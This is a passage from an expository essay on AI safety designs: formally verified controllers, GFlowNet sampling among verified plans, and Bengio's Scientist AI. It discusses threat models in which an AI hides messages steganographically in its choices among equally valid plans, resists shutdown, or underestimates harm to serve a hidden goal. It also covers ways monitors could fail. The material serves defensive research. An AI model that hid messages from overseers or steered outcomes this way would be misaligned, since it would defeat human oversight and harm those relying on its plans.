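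Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a more careful definition of harm. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level, and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Somebody has to choose the default and assign a utility to each outcome. For the reservoir, the definition would have to cover farmers downstream as well as households in the town. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point, and say that putting it into practice in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

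### Credal sets and worst-case evaluation

When nobody can justify a single probability, the framework lets the world model use a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For each state and action, the model returns a set of possible distributions over what happens next. A worst-case evaluation accepts a policy only if it meets the specification for every distribution in the set.

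For example, the town's engineers might know only that the refill chance is between 0.7 and 0.8 and may vary from day to day. The function $V$ above still works because its expected value falls when the refill chance is above 0.7, so the guarantee covers the whole set.

If the engineers widen the range to include 0.6, selling 19 units carries a worst-case risk of running dry of 1.2%, so the maximizer has to keep 23 units and sell seven. Averaging over the possibilities would have been less cautious. If the engineers assigned a probability of one in 2,000 to a refill chance of 0.6 and the remaining probability to a refill chance of 0.7, the average risk of selling 19 units would be 0.0095%, and the plan would pass.

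Worst-case reasoning without any probabilities would be too cautious. A run of 29 dry days is possible, and it would leave the town with one unit of water if it had sold nothing and none if it had sold a single unit, so no sale could pass. Credal sets avoid this by keeping probabilities for the weather and using ranges only where the uncertainty can't be reduced to a number.

Human behaviour is the main example of something hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing possible behaviours for each person and requiring the policy to be safe under all of them. If the list is too short, the policy may depend on people behaving as expected, and if it is too long, no useful policy will meet the requirement.

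### Soares's reading

Nate Soares, commenting on the 2022 draft, suggested why this mixture of probability and worst-case reasoning might produce mild behaviour. He imagined a theorem whose proof would yield a policy for a limited task, such as putting strawberries on a plate. If a hostile AI proposed a policy with a hidden harmful step, he suggested, the convex set would contain a model in which the harm is visible, so the policy would fail in the worst case. Enough of the model would stay probabilistic for some reasonable policies to pass.

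Soares thought this argument depended heavily on the convex sets. He wrote that if the idea was sound, there should be a small example in which the only policies that pass are doing "some new breed of optimization", milder than satisficing and different from meliorizing (replacing the current option whenever a better one turns up). This was the demonstration on davidad's list.

The 2024 paper has no such example among its eight, which are applications such as translating computer code, driving cars and screening DNA orders. The 2026 thesis doesn't include one either.

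In the reservoir example, widening the credal set cut the sale from 19 units to seven without any change to the search, so worst-case evaluation can make a maximizer behave more modestly. But the maximizer still sells every unit that the proof allows. If the true refill chance is 0.55, slightly outside the wider range, the reservoir has about a 1% chance of running dry under the maximizer, against 0.7% under the controller that sells five. The gap between the two controllers is much smaller than before, and both now break the limit. Achieving what Soares described would require a theorem that also rules out going right up to the limit, and in this example only a change to the specification would do that.

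Soares summarized the idea without defending it. He listed two difficulties he considered obvious: finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI, and any AI that can find one also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

### Objections to formal guarantees

The most common objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, its existence would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

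The second reply is the least convincing. An AI can succeed at a plan by watching what happens and correcting its course, but a proof has to hold in advance for everything that might happen. An accurate model might also exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit. The third reply is true, but approaches differ in how demanding their assumptions are. People can check a quantilizer's assumption about its base distribution by watching ordinary behaviour, while a verified maximizer needs a model that is accurate even for plans nobody has tried.

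Dalrymple once made a related objection, criticizing Russell on the grounds that no formal model can prove anything about real effects because a model is not the world itself. He later came to think that good enough models were plausible. When a commenter raised unknown physics, he replied that researchers would need to patch some holes that an AI could exploit, but that he expected few of them. He may be right about physics, but this is harder to believe for towns and people. The 2024 paper concedes that even a perfect physical model wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

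People are poor at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so a reader asked why those who have to approve the specification shouldn't judge the outcomes informally instead. Dalrymple answered that informal judgment is inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He wanted to formalize only a property strong enough to limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, not everything people value. He compared this approach to law, which in his view has reduced harm by drawing increasingly formal lines around it. The comparison suggests a weakness, since a determined search for legal ways to do harm often succeeds.

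Critics have also doubted that the approach avoids the problem of aligning a powerful AI. Soares had objected to a related proposal by Eric Drexler because at least one of its components would have to be a general AI, so the whole alignment problem would remain. Dalrymple accepted that his plan has such a component, but wrote that formal specifications and model-checking would direct it at the right objective. He also relied on search algorithms in which a clever AI affects only the speed, so it can delay a correct answer but can't produce a false one. This protects the verifier from the AI, but not the world model or the specification, which people write with help from weaker AI.

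A more practical concern is that proofs about even simple software currently take a great deal of specialized work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of it, and point out that developers could reuse a good specification for each new system, whereas they have to repeat testing every time.

None of these replies substitutes for mild optimization where the model or specification is incomplete. The framework itself does not limit optimization, and it does not need to if the model and specification are accurate for every controller the search could return, because the checker then replaces the limit. However, testing can show at most that they are accurate for ordinary controllers. If they are accurate only for those, the framework's argument fails under a strong search, and a limit on the search is essential.

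### ARIA drops the controller work

ARIA planned to fund the part of the workflow that would have produced such controllers. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued in April, offered £18 million of the programme's £59 million to a single non-profit organization. One of its four technical objectives was to train policies that perform a task well and carry safety guarantees for a limited period, with a backup policy for when verification fails. Another was to develop a verifier that would reject any plan whose estimated chance of breaking the specification was above a threshold. None of the objectives included a limit on the search, and ARIA wanted the results to outperform uncertified systems.

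ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway, and thought ARIA would probably have selected no team. Ammann reports that the £18 million went to the programme's tools for writing and checking formal models. She adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely to come in time, so the programme shifted towards making society more resilient.

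Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall.

Verified software is an easier case for a strong search. The designers can state exactly which messages a firewall should let through, and much of the system's behaviour lies in a formal space that they defined, somewhat like the small spaces in which Yudkowsky allows a search for the best solution. The remaining gaps are mostly in the hardware and in the assumptions about attackers. ARIA plans to test these gaps. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes teams that work in eight-week cycles and a red-teaming partner that attacks each system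 they verify. This should provide useful evidence of whether a proof survives a hard search for its gaps, though only in software.

Bounded controllers for physical systems are now a later goal. Ammann still wants to certify combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup once the tools are good enough, but the programme ends in 2027. Better general models may well make it easier to write world models and find proofs, as Dalrymple expects, but that alone wouldn't make the controllers milder, since a model that is good at proofs could certify the sale of 19 units as easily as the sale of five.

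## Sampling at random among plans that pass verification

A certificate shows that a controller meets its specification, but many other controllers may meet it too. In the reservoir example, the checker would pass any controller that sells between zero and 19 units of water, so something other than the proof has to determine which one is used. A maximizer picks 19. When several plans tie on the task score, as they often do, the AI that searches for plans is free to choose among them.

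Suppose the town wants its treatment plant repaired, and the job includes ten trivial decisions with two options each, such as which of two identical pumps to service first. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ plans, all equally good and equally safe. An AI that picks the plan can encode a ten-bit message in these decisions, enough for two letters of the alphabet. davidad worried that a malicious system could use this kind of steganography, hiding harmful messages in irrelevant details of a design that it then proves safe. The message might be meant for a person, an insecure computer system or a machine that synthesizes biological sequences. Checking the plan against its specification doesn't help, since every version passes. For the hardest cases, davidad proposed drawing the plan at random and suggested using a GFlowNet.

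### How a GFlowNet samples

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a neural network trained to sample objects with probability proportional to a given positive score. If three plans score 6, 3 and 1, it returns them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a maximizer always returns the first. An early use was in chemistry, where researchers want a varied set of candidate molecules. The network assembles each molecule from building blocks, and the score estimates how strongly it binds to a target protein.

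Building objects step by step causes a problem when several routes lead to the same object. Suppose a repair plan can cover the pump (score 3), the valve (score 1) or both (score 6). The network starts with an empty plan, adds one repair, and then either stops or adds the other, so two routes lead to the plan for both repairs. A method that sampled routes in proportion to the finished plan's score would count that plan twice and return it 75% of the time.

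Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a training condition that corrects for this. For every route $s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_n = x$ from the empty plan to a finished plan $x$,

$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t).$$

Here $R(x)$ is the score of plan $x$, and $Z$ is the network's estimate of the sum of all the scores. $P_F$ gives the probability of each step forwards. $P_B$ gives the probability of each step backwards from the finished plan, which determines how the plan's score is divided among the routes that lead to it. The formula describes something like water flowing through pipes, where $Z$ units enter at the start and $R(x)$ units must leave at each plan $x$.

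In the repair example $Z = 10$. If the two routes to the double repair share the credit equally, the network should start with the pump 60% of the time and the valve 40%. After the pump it should stop half the time, and after the valve a quarter of the time. It then produces the plan for both repairs with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, as it should. The condition holds for the route that starts with the pump because $10 \times 0.6 \times 0.5$ and $6 \times 0.5$ are both 3.

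After the network builds a plan, training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the equation. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if this error is zero for every possible route, the network samples plans with probability exactly proportional to their score.

A trained GFlowNet is in effect a soft optimizer with score $\log R$, a uniform base distribution over plans, and $\beta = 1$. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* recasts GFlowNet training as reinforcement learning with entropy regularization, an extra reward for keeping choices unpredictable. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) adds that this equivalence holds when $P_B$ is fixed.

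Sampling in proportion to a score is therefore mild only if the score doesn't strongly favor the top plans. If the designers raised the three scores to the tenth power, the network would return the top plan 99.9% of the time. For davidad's purpose, the simplest choice is to give each plan that passes verification a score of 1 and the rest a score of nearly 0, which makes all 1,024 repair plans equally likely.

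### Five ways to remove the choice

davidad set out a series of measures, starting with the easiest case:

1. Ask for an answer that is provably unique. If only one plan meets the specification, the AI has nothing to choose.
2. Merge answers that differ only in form. If two plans list the same jobs in a different order, sorting the list makes them identical.
3. If merging is too hard, keep the plan inside the secure computer and let users only ask it questions, such as what to do next. The users must prove that equivalent plans would give the same replies.
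4. If the plans really do behave differently, prove an upper limit on how many kinds of behaviour meet the specification.
5. If there are too many kinds, use entropy regularization to spread the probability over them, and bound the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the centre of all correct behaviours. The random numbers should come from a certified source, so that the AI can't pick them.

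He wanted to keep the room for hidden messages very low, and suggested that 2 bits a day might be acceptable.

ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals included something like the first measure. In one of its diagrams, a highly advanced AI, too unsafe to deploy directly, supplies certificates of the "correctness and uniqueness" of its solution. But uniqueness can conflict with mildness, because an obvious way to get a unique answer is to ask for the best one. In the reservoir example, only one controller sells as much as the proof allows. Requiring that controller would leave the AI no room for a hidden message, but it would also give the town the most extreme plan that passes verification.

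### Measuring the free choice

If $N$ plans are equally acceptable, the centre of all correct behaviours is a uniform draw from the $N$ plans. The divergence of a policy $\pi$ from it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log_2 N - H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable its choice is. For the 1,024 repair plans:

| How the system chooses | Free choice |
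|---|---|
| Always the same plan | 10 bits |
| A favoured plan half the time, otherwise any plan at random | 4 bits |
| A random plan from a favoured quarter | 2 bits |
| A random plan from all 1,024 | 0 bits |

The figure limits how much the AI can tell an outsider through its choice of plan. An allowance of 2 bits a day adds up to 730 bits a year, or about 90 characters of plain text.

A commenter in the same discussion doubted that designers could make the leak that small, because the computation required usually grows as the permitted leak shrinks. They thought a leak of about one bit per sentence was feasible. At that rate, a plan of 1,000 sentences could leak 1,000 bits, or 500 days' worth of davidad's allowance. That limit would still stop the AI from leaking a gigabyte.

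Proving that a policy stays within any such limit is difficult, and davidad said he had not worked out the details. He hoped for either a strict bound or an estimate that is very probably close to the truth. The training error alone can't provide either. Suppose there is only one route to each of the 1,024 plans, and the network always returns the same plan and estimates $Z$ at 1. Both sides of the balance equation equal 1 for that plan, so the error is zero on everything the network produces, even though its free choice is the full 10 bits.

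The proof by Whitammer and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring training to cover every route, which is hard to ensure when there are too many routes to list. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows a milder version of the failure on a small test problem, where a trained GFlowNet may oversample a region it already fits well and misrepresent other likely regions.

The fourth measure on davidad's list could help with the fifth, because a proven upper bound on the number of plans can be used as $N$. The bound has to be tight, though. If designers can prove only that there are at most $2^{20}$ plans (about a million) when there are really 1,024, the formula gives 10 bits even for a uniformly random draw.

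The source of the randomness matters too, because an AI that could discard draws it didn't like would regain up to 10 bits of choice from 1,024 attempts. Dalrymple's thesis for the ARIA programme describes a suitable tool, although for a different purpose. The checker compares the random numbers used in a computation with those from a verifiable public beacon. The operators would also have to accept the first plan drawn rather than redraw.

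### Comparison with a quantilizer

A quantilizer and davidad's sampler both choose at random from a trusted set. The quantilizer's base distribution is ordinary behaviour, and sampling from it at random limits how far the system can exploit a faulty score. davidad's sampler draws from plans already proved acceptable, and the randomness stops the AI from using the choice among them for its own purposes.

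A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction $q$ diverges from its base distribution by $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so it can be compared with a KL limit. With $q = 1/4$ the divergence is 2 bits, the same as davidad's daily allowance. The quantilizer gives a stronger guarantee for the same number of bits, because it makes no plan more than four times as likely as under the base distribution. Any one of the 1,024 repair plans therefore has at most a 0.4% chance. A policy that only has to keep its KL divergence within 2 bits can return one particular plan about 29% of the time. If that plan contains a danger that the specification misses, the KL limit offers little protection, for the same reason that Kwa and colleagues gave about KL penalties.

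A uniform draw offers some protection against gaps in the world model. In the reservoir example, 20 controllers pass verification. If the real refill chance is 0.6, a controller drawn at random has a 0.17% risk of letting the reservoir run dry, which is about a seventh of the maximizer's 1.2% but still 17 times the permitted limit.

This benefit depends on most passing plans being reasonable, and they might not be. Plans that repair the pump and also demolish an empty library would pass a specification that mentions only injuries, and there could be far more plans with pointless extras than without them. A quantilizer based on what repair crews normally do would rarely sample such a plan. davidad expected that enough GFlowNet training would also penalize complicated plans, which should make pointless extras rarer.

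One commenter objected that an AI can manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no complexity, and that a penalty on complexity would also remove some helpful plans. They added that hidden messages are only one way for a malicious system to do harm, so preventing them doesn't guarantee safety.

When many plans pass verification and designers can't narrow them to one, the argument against hidden messages depends on random sampling. If the AI's preferred plan were used instead, the AI would again control which of the passing plans is chosen, and no other part of the verification process would detect the change. Sampling adds nothing to the guarantee against harms the specification covers, because the proof already applies to every plan in the set.

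### Keeping the future open

davidad's objective against lock-in applies the same idea to outcomes. As a formula, it is

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o \mid \text{goal met})\big),$$

where $o$ is the course of events. davidad argued that locking in one path removes far more uncertainty than it takes to reach a reasonable level of risk. For example, if 90% of ordinary futures contain no catastrophe, restricting the world to those futures takes only 0.15 bits. Settling ten open yes-or-no questions in advance would add 10 bits.

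A commenter argued that the objective also penalizes some changes people would want. A specification never covers everything people care about, so they would want some of the facts it leaves out to become more likely.

The formula also doesn't depend on who makes each decision. An AI that tossed a fair coin for each of the ten questions and enforced the results would match the ordinary futures exactly and incur no penalty, even though the townspeople would have lost control of all ten decisions. To prevent this, designers would have to count who made each decision as part of the outcome.

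davidad's fallback was a deadline. The commenter asked whether a deadline would also end any guarantee about what happens afterwards, and it would, unless the specification covers a longer period than the reward.

### What researchers have tested

davidad wanted to fund an experiment on hidden messages by the end of 2025. He described it as in the style of "sleeper agents", after a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly in certain circumstances and found that the behaviour survived safety training. A comparable experiment would presumably train a model to hide messages in verified designs, then check whether GFlowNet training removes them.

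ARIA's public accounts of the programme give no sign that this happened. The agency cancelled the main machine-learning work, which was not due to start until 2026. ARIA's funding page says the first phase paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. The subject doesn't come up in ARIA's November 2025 interview with davidad about the change of direction.

Other researchers have used GFlowNets widely, but for different purposes. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists work on molecules, biological sequences, evolutionary trees, combinatorial optimization and the fine-tuning of language models. *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets* (2025) uses them to find varied solutions to maths problems, and *Generative Flow Networks for Model Adaptation in Digital Twins of Natural Systems* (2026) uses them to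 adjust simulations of natural systems. Variety matters in these projects because several good answers may be useful. None of them tests whether a system trying to send a message can still do so despite the sampling, which would require training a model to resist it.

In his talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, the computer scientist Adam Kalai addresses a closely related problem. He explains that an image of a cat may contain hidden instructions that are provably hard to detect or remove. His approach compares the probabilities that several models give to each possible output, and declines to answer when the models agree too little. Suppose one model draws uniformly from 1,024 harmless images and another always picks whichever of them carries its message. The two distributions overlap by only 1/1,024, so the system would nearly always decline. Unlike davidad's method, this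 approach doesn't require defining the set of all correct behaviours, but it relies on enough of the models being safe.

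## Scientist AI: sampling explanations instead of maximizing reward

GFlowNets also appear in a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop them. While davidad wanted to sample at random from verified plans, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes sampling explanations. Its "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain its data, weigh them against each other, and use them to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. It would have no goals in the world and take no actions in it.

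Proponents of Scientist AI offer it as an alternative to the AI agents that companies are building now. They argue that both standard ways of training agents can produce dangerous goals. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for results, and a capable enough agent could get the most reward by seizing control of whatever gives the reward and preventing people from switching the agent off. Imitating human text may teach a model human drives, including the drive to survive.

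### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of three properties, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has almost no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal.

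A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to match the frequencies in its data is not goal-directed, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one class twice the weight of another. A language model trained only to predict text has no preference either, but a simple program can turn it into an agent by putting a goal in its prompt and acting on its output.

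In their view, a system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to cause the loss of control they fear, so removing any one would remove most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but, for redundancy, removes goal-directedness and limits affordances to reporting probabilities. Like the language model, it could still become part of an agent if somebody repeatedly asked it what an agent would do next and then did it.

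### Theories and answers

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories, which are sets of cause-and-effect statements in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine is a neural network that estimates the probability that a candidate answer to a question is true.

Bengio and colleagues compare this split to the game of Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games generated from the rules. Likewise, the inference machine could train on examples that the world model generates. Its accuracy would then depend mostly on computing power, whereas the accuracy of a system that imitates human answers depends on how many answers people have written.

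A language model estimates how likely people are to write a sentence, not how likely the sentence is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the two before training starts. For example, a Flat Earth Society FAQ is rewritten as "the FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", which is true even though the FAQ is wrong. The system learns that the claim was made and treats the claim itself as a hypothesis, to which it may assign a very low probability. Since the system has to explain why people write what they do, it should be able to learn from their words without adopting their goals.

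### How the system forms a posterior

Suppose a town wants to line its water pipes with a new coating. Other towns have run ten trials, all in winter, and nobody fell ill. Three theories could explain this:

| Theory | Prior weight | Chance of ten trials without illness | Posterior | Chance of illness this summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coating is harmless | 1 | 99% | 88.9% | 0.1% |
| It is toxic in warm water only | 1/8 | 99% | 11.1% | 90% |
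| It is always toxic | 1 | 0.00000001% | Almost 0% | 90% |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each theory a prior weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. The warm-water theory has an extra condition, which takes three more bits in this example, so its weight is 1/8.
2. Work out how probable the data are under each theory. This is the theory's likelihood. The first two theories fit the winter trials equally well.
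3. Multiply the prior weight by the likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%. This gives the posterior.
4. Answer the question by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The chance of illness this summer is $0.889 \times 0.001 + 0.111 \times 0.9$, or about 10%.

A system that kept only the best theory would put the chance of illness at 0.1%. If the two leading theories were equally long, the posterior would weight them equally, and the average would be about 45%. A system that kept only one would answer either 0.1% or 90%, depending on which it found. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training methods have this fault, because they reward a network as much for committing to one good explanation as for keeping several.

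Nobody can list every possible theory, so the system has to sample them. A GFlowNet would draw each theory with probability proportional to its prior weight times its likelihood, and the system would average over the draws. Most of the caution comes from this averaging, so the system needs many draws. A single draw returns the harmless theory eight times out of nine, so relying on one is nearly as overconfident as picking the best theory. Ten draws miss the warm-water theory 31% of the time, and fifty draws miss it 0.3% of the time.

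### The same formula as soft optimization

In soft optimization, let the options be theories $T$, the score be the log-likelihood of the data $D$, the base distribution be the prior $P_0$, and $\beta$ be 1. The objective is then

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\pi}[\log P(D\mid T)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P_0).$$

By Bayes' rule, $P_0(T)\,P(D\mid T) = P(D)\,P(T\mid D)$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

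$$\log P(D) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,P(T\mid D)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ is the posterior. A soft optimizer with these settings therefore samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior.

For other values of $\beta$, the solution is $\pi(T) \propto P_0(T)\,P(D\mid T)^{1/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to whichever theory fits best, however small its lead. Suppose the warm-water theory fits the trials 1% worse than the harmless theory. At $\beta = 1$, the warm-water theory's posterior is still 11%, and the estimated chance of illness is about 10%. At $\beta = 0.001$, its probability falls to about five in a million, and the estimate falls to 0.1%. The system would then report that a possibly poisonous coating is safe, so its caution depends on the limit on optimization. Designers can change that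 limit, since Bengio and colleagues note that a different "temperature" can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer.

Even at $\beta = 1$, the limit weakens as evidence accumulates, because the score adds up over observations while the prior stays the same. If a theory makes each observation 10% more probable than its rival does, 100 observations multiply its odds against that rival by about 13,800. That is how learning should work, but it means that the posterior supports caution only on questions that the data leave open. Whether the coating is safe in summer is one of those questions, and a thousand more winter trials wouldn't settle it. If the likelihoods are wrong, more data can make the system confident in a false theory.

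### A theory is not an action

A quantilizer draws an action and carries it out, so its base distribution has to consist mostly of harmless actions. Scientist AI draws theories instead, and drawing the theory that the coating is poisonous doesn't harm anyone, so its prior only has to give the true theory a reasonable probability.

The posterior doesn't limit what people do with the Scientist AI's answers. Someone could ask for the probability that each of a million plans succeeds, then carry out the plan with the highest. Together, that person and the AI would be a maximizer, and a better one than the person alone, because the AI's probabilities would be more accurate.

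Although the system samples theories, the ideal answer to a question is a single number. Bengio and colleagues rely on this for safety, because if each question has exactly one correct probability, a hidden agent inside the network cannot influence anyone by choosing among answers. davidad's first measure against hidden messages, a provably unique answer, works the same way. In practice a network only approximates the correct number. If the true answer is 10.1% and the network may be off by one percentage point either way, reporting two decimal places gives it about 200 possible answers, or between seven and eight bits of free choice.

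A question that assumes something impossible has no correct answer. A conditional probability is the chance that the event and the condition both occur, divided by the chance of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system reject questions whose assumptions contradict each other or are extremely improbable.

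### What people would use it for

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to speed up research, to act as a guardrail that estimates whether an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and to help people work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. They want an adviser without goals for the last use, because an agent might recommend code with hidden back doors.

The Scientist AI proposal would also use sampling to choose experiments, a usual part of research that seems to need an agent. A second network would propose each experiment with a probability that rises with the information it is likely to provide about which theory is true. In the coating example, the system starts with about 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the theories. Another winter trial would provide almost no information, because the two leading theories predict the same result. A summer trial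 would reduce the uncertainty by about 0.41 bits on average.

The summer trial also has about a 10% chance of making people ill. Information gain doesn't measure that risk, so Bengio and colleagues would also put a guardrail on the choice of experiments. A laboratory test in warm water could distinguish the theories without exposing anyone.

### Theories that the system never finds

The calculation for the coating works only if the list of theories includes the warm-water theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The explorer can measure the height of any spot, but can't be sure of having found every peak without visiting every spot. They suggest starting the system with all existing human theories, so that it at least doesn't miss something people already know.

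A smaller error is to find the right theory but get some of its details wrong. Researchers have methods for estimating such errors, and the designers could respond by lowering the risk they accept. Those methods don't reveal a missing theory, so if the system never generates the warm-water theory, it reports a 0.1% risk with no sign that anything is wrong.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define this kind of overconfidence using a tolerance $\rho$. A prediction fails if it is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while the true posterior is more than $\rho$ away from the same end. With $\rho = 0.1$, a prediction of 0.1% fails when the posterior is 10.1%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior, which is most of what needs proving. The result also weights failures by how often people ask each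 question, so a question that almost nobody asks can keep its wrong answer, and a strong search for plans would tend to involve such questions.

Bengio and colleagues also expect limited computing power to make their system favour manageable theories, just as chemists use approximations because nobody can calculate the behaviour of large molecules directly from quantum physics. They count this as a safety advantage, since a theory with a hidden agenda would need extra computation. The same preference would disadvantage a true theory about a danger that is difficult to simulate.

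### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can change what happens even if the predictor has no goals, because people act on it. Suppose a town's shops have a 10% chance of running out of bottled water if the published forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, people rush to buy water and the chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be correct once published, and the choice between them largely determines whether there is a shortage.

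An AI that cared about the accuracy of its forecasts would prefer the shortage because its expected error would be lower. The expected squared error of a correct forecast $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% one. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in general terms the danger that a system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions may try to make the world more predictable.

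The main defence is to keep the results of predictions out of training. Training uses a fixed dataset and changes only the network's parameters, so the network never earns a better score because a shortage happened. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to follow a plan over time.

They would also ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody reads the answer. The forecast for the shops would then be 10%, which also happens to be correct once published. But publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If a forecast says a mountain road will be quiet, every driver who reads it may take that road. A second copy of the system would therefore check whether releasing the answer could cause harm.

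The 2026 paper replaces the hypothetical world with a condition on the published forecast. The network, which Bengio and colleagues now call the Predictor and write as $Q$, estimates what would happen if the system published a particular number $q$. A forecast is consistent if

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\big),$$

where $y$ is the event, $x$ is the context, and "do" means that the system sets the number from outside and doesn't treat it as evidence about the past. In the example, 10% and 99% both satisfy the condition. Separate code that people can inspect, called the scaffold, then chooses between them by explicit rules, such as preferring the safer outcome.

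Sometimes no forecast is consistent with the outcome it leads to. Suppose people ignore a flood warning that puts the chance of injuries below 50%, leaving the actual chance at 60%, while a higher forecast prompts an evacuation that cuts it to 20%. Every forecast is then wrong. The scaffold would publish roughly the least inconsistent number, here just under 50%, which is only about ten points too low but leaves people in the path of the flood. Choosing the most consistent forecast can therefore conflict with choosing the safest one, and somebody has to decide which comes first.

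This approach still requires a choice between possible futures, but it moves that choice from a neural network to code, where people can at least see it.

### A test for having no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "disinterested" if its training does not favor any outcome its predictions might cause. They express this as a symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should not change how the training process behaves.

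In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the predictor's forecast whenever that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor with a hidden preference for one number, such as 5, could steer towards it by forecasting a likely rise when the number is below 5 and a likely fall when it is above.

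Up and down are mirror images here, so a symmetrical predictor must push upwards at −3 as hard as it pushes downwards at 3, and can't push at all at 0. The predictor that steers towards 5 breaks this rule because it pushes upwards at 0. One that steers towards 0 obeys the rule, so the test doesn't exclude every hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the protection grows with the number of such symmetries in the world. They require symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Outsiders could hardly check the training process for symmetry by looking at a system's answers.

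### What LawZero has produced

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and has since secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

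LawZero's formal safety case for the Predictor, published in July 2026, contains definitions, assumptions and proofs but no experiments. It sets out requirements for converting text into statements about who claimed what, but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. It also adds a component called the Explainer, which generates statements that might help answer a question. The Predictor then estimates how likely those statements are to be true and averages over them.

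They also describe tests for a working system, whose answers should stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated, but should differ between "X is true" and "somebody claimed X". The full design rules out starting from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. But they suggest that fine-tuning one with their method could provide evidence about whether the method makes a system safer or more accurate.

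The 2025 paper cites work by other researchers that tested some parts of the method, using GFlowNets to generate causal theories and approximately sample them from the posterior. This work covered only narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than leading AI models. The method has not yet been shown to work at a larger scale. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune existing models as guardrails, which would give weaker assurances.

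*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component among several. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the consequences, and other parts of the system would provide independent verification and operational controls.

### Whether training could produce goals anyway

Scientist AI may be mild in how it chooses theories, but its training is a strong optimization process in which developers would repeatedly adjust a very large network to reduce its error. Safety researchers worry that such training can produce an inner optimizer, a network that does well in training but pursues its own goal. Such a network could answer most questions honestly but underestimate harm when doing so served its goal.

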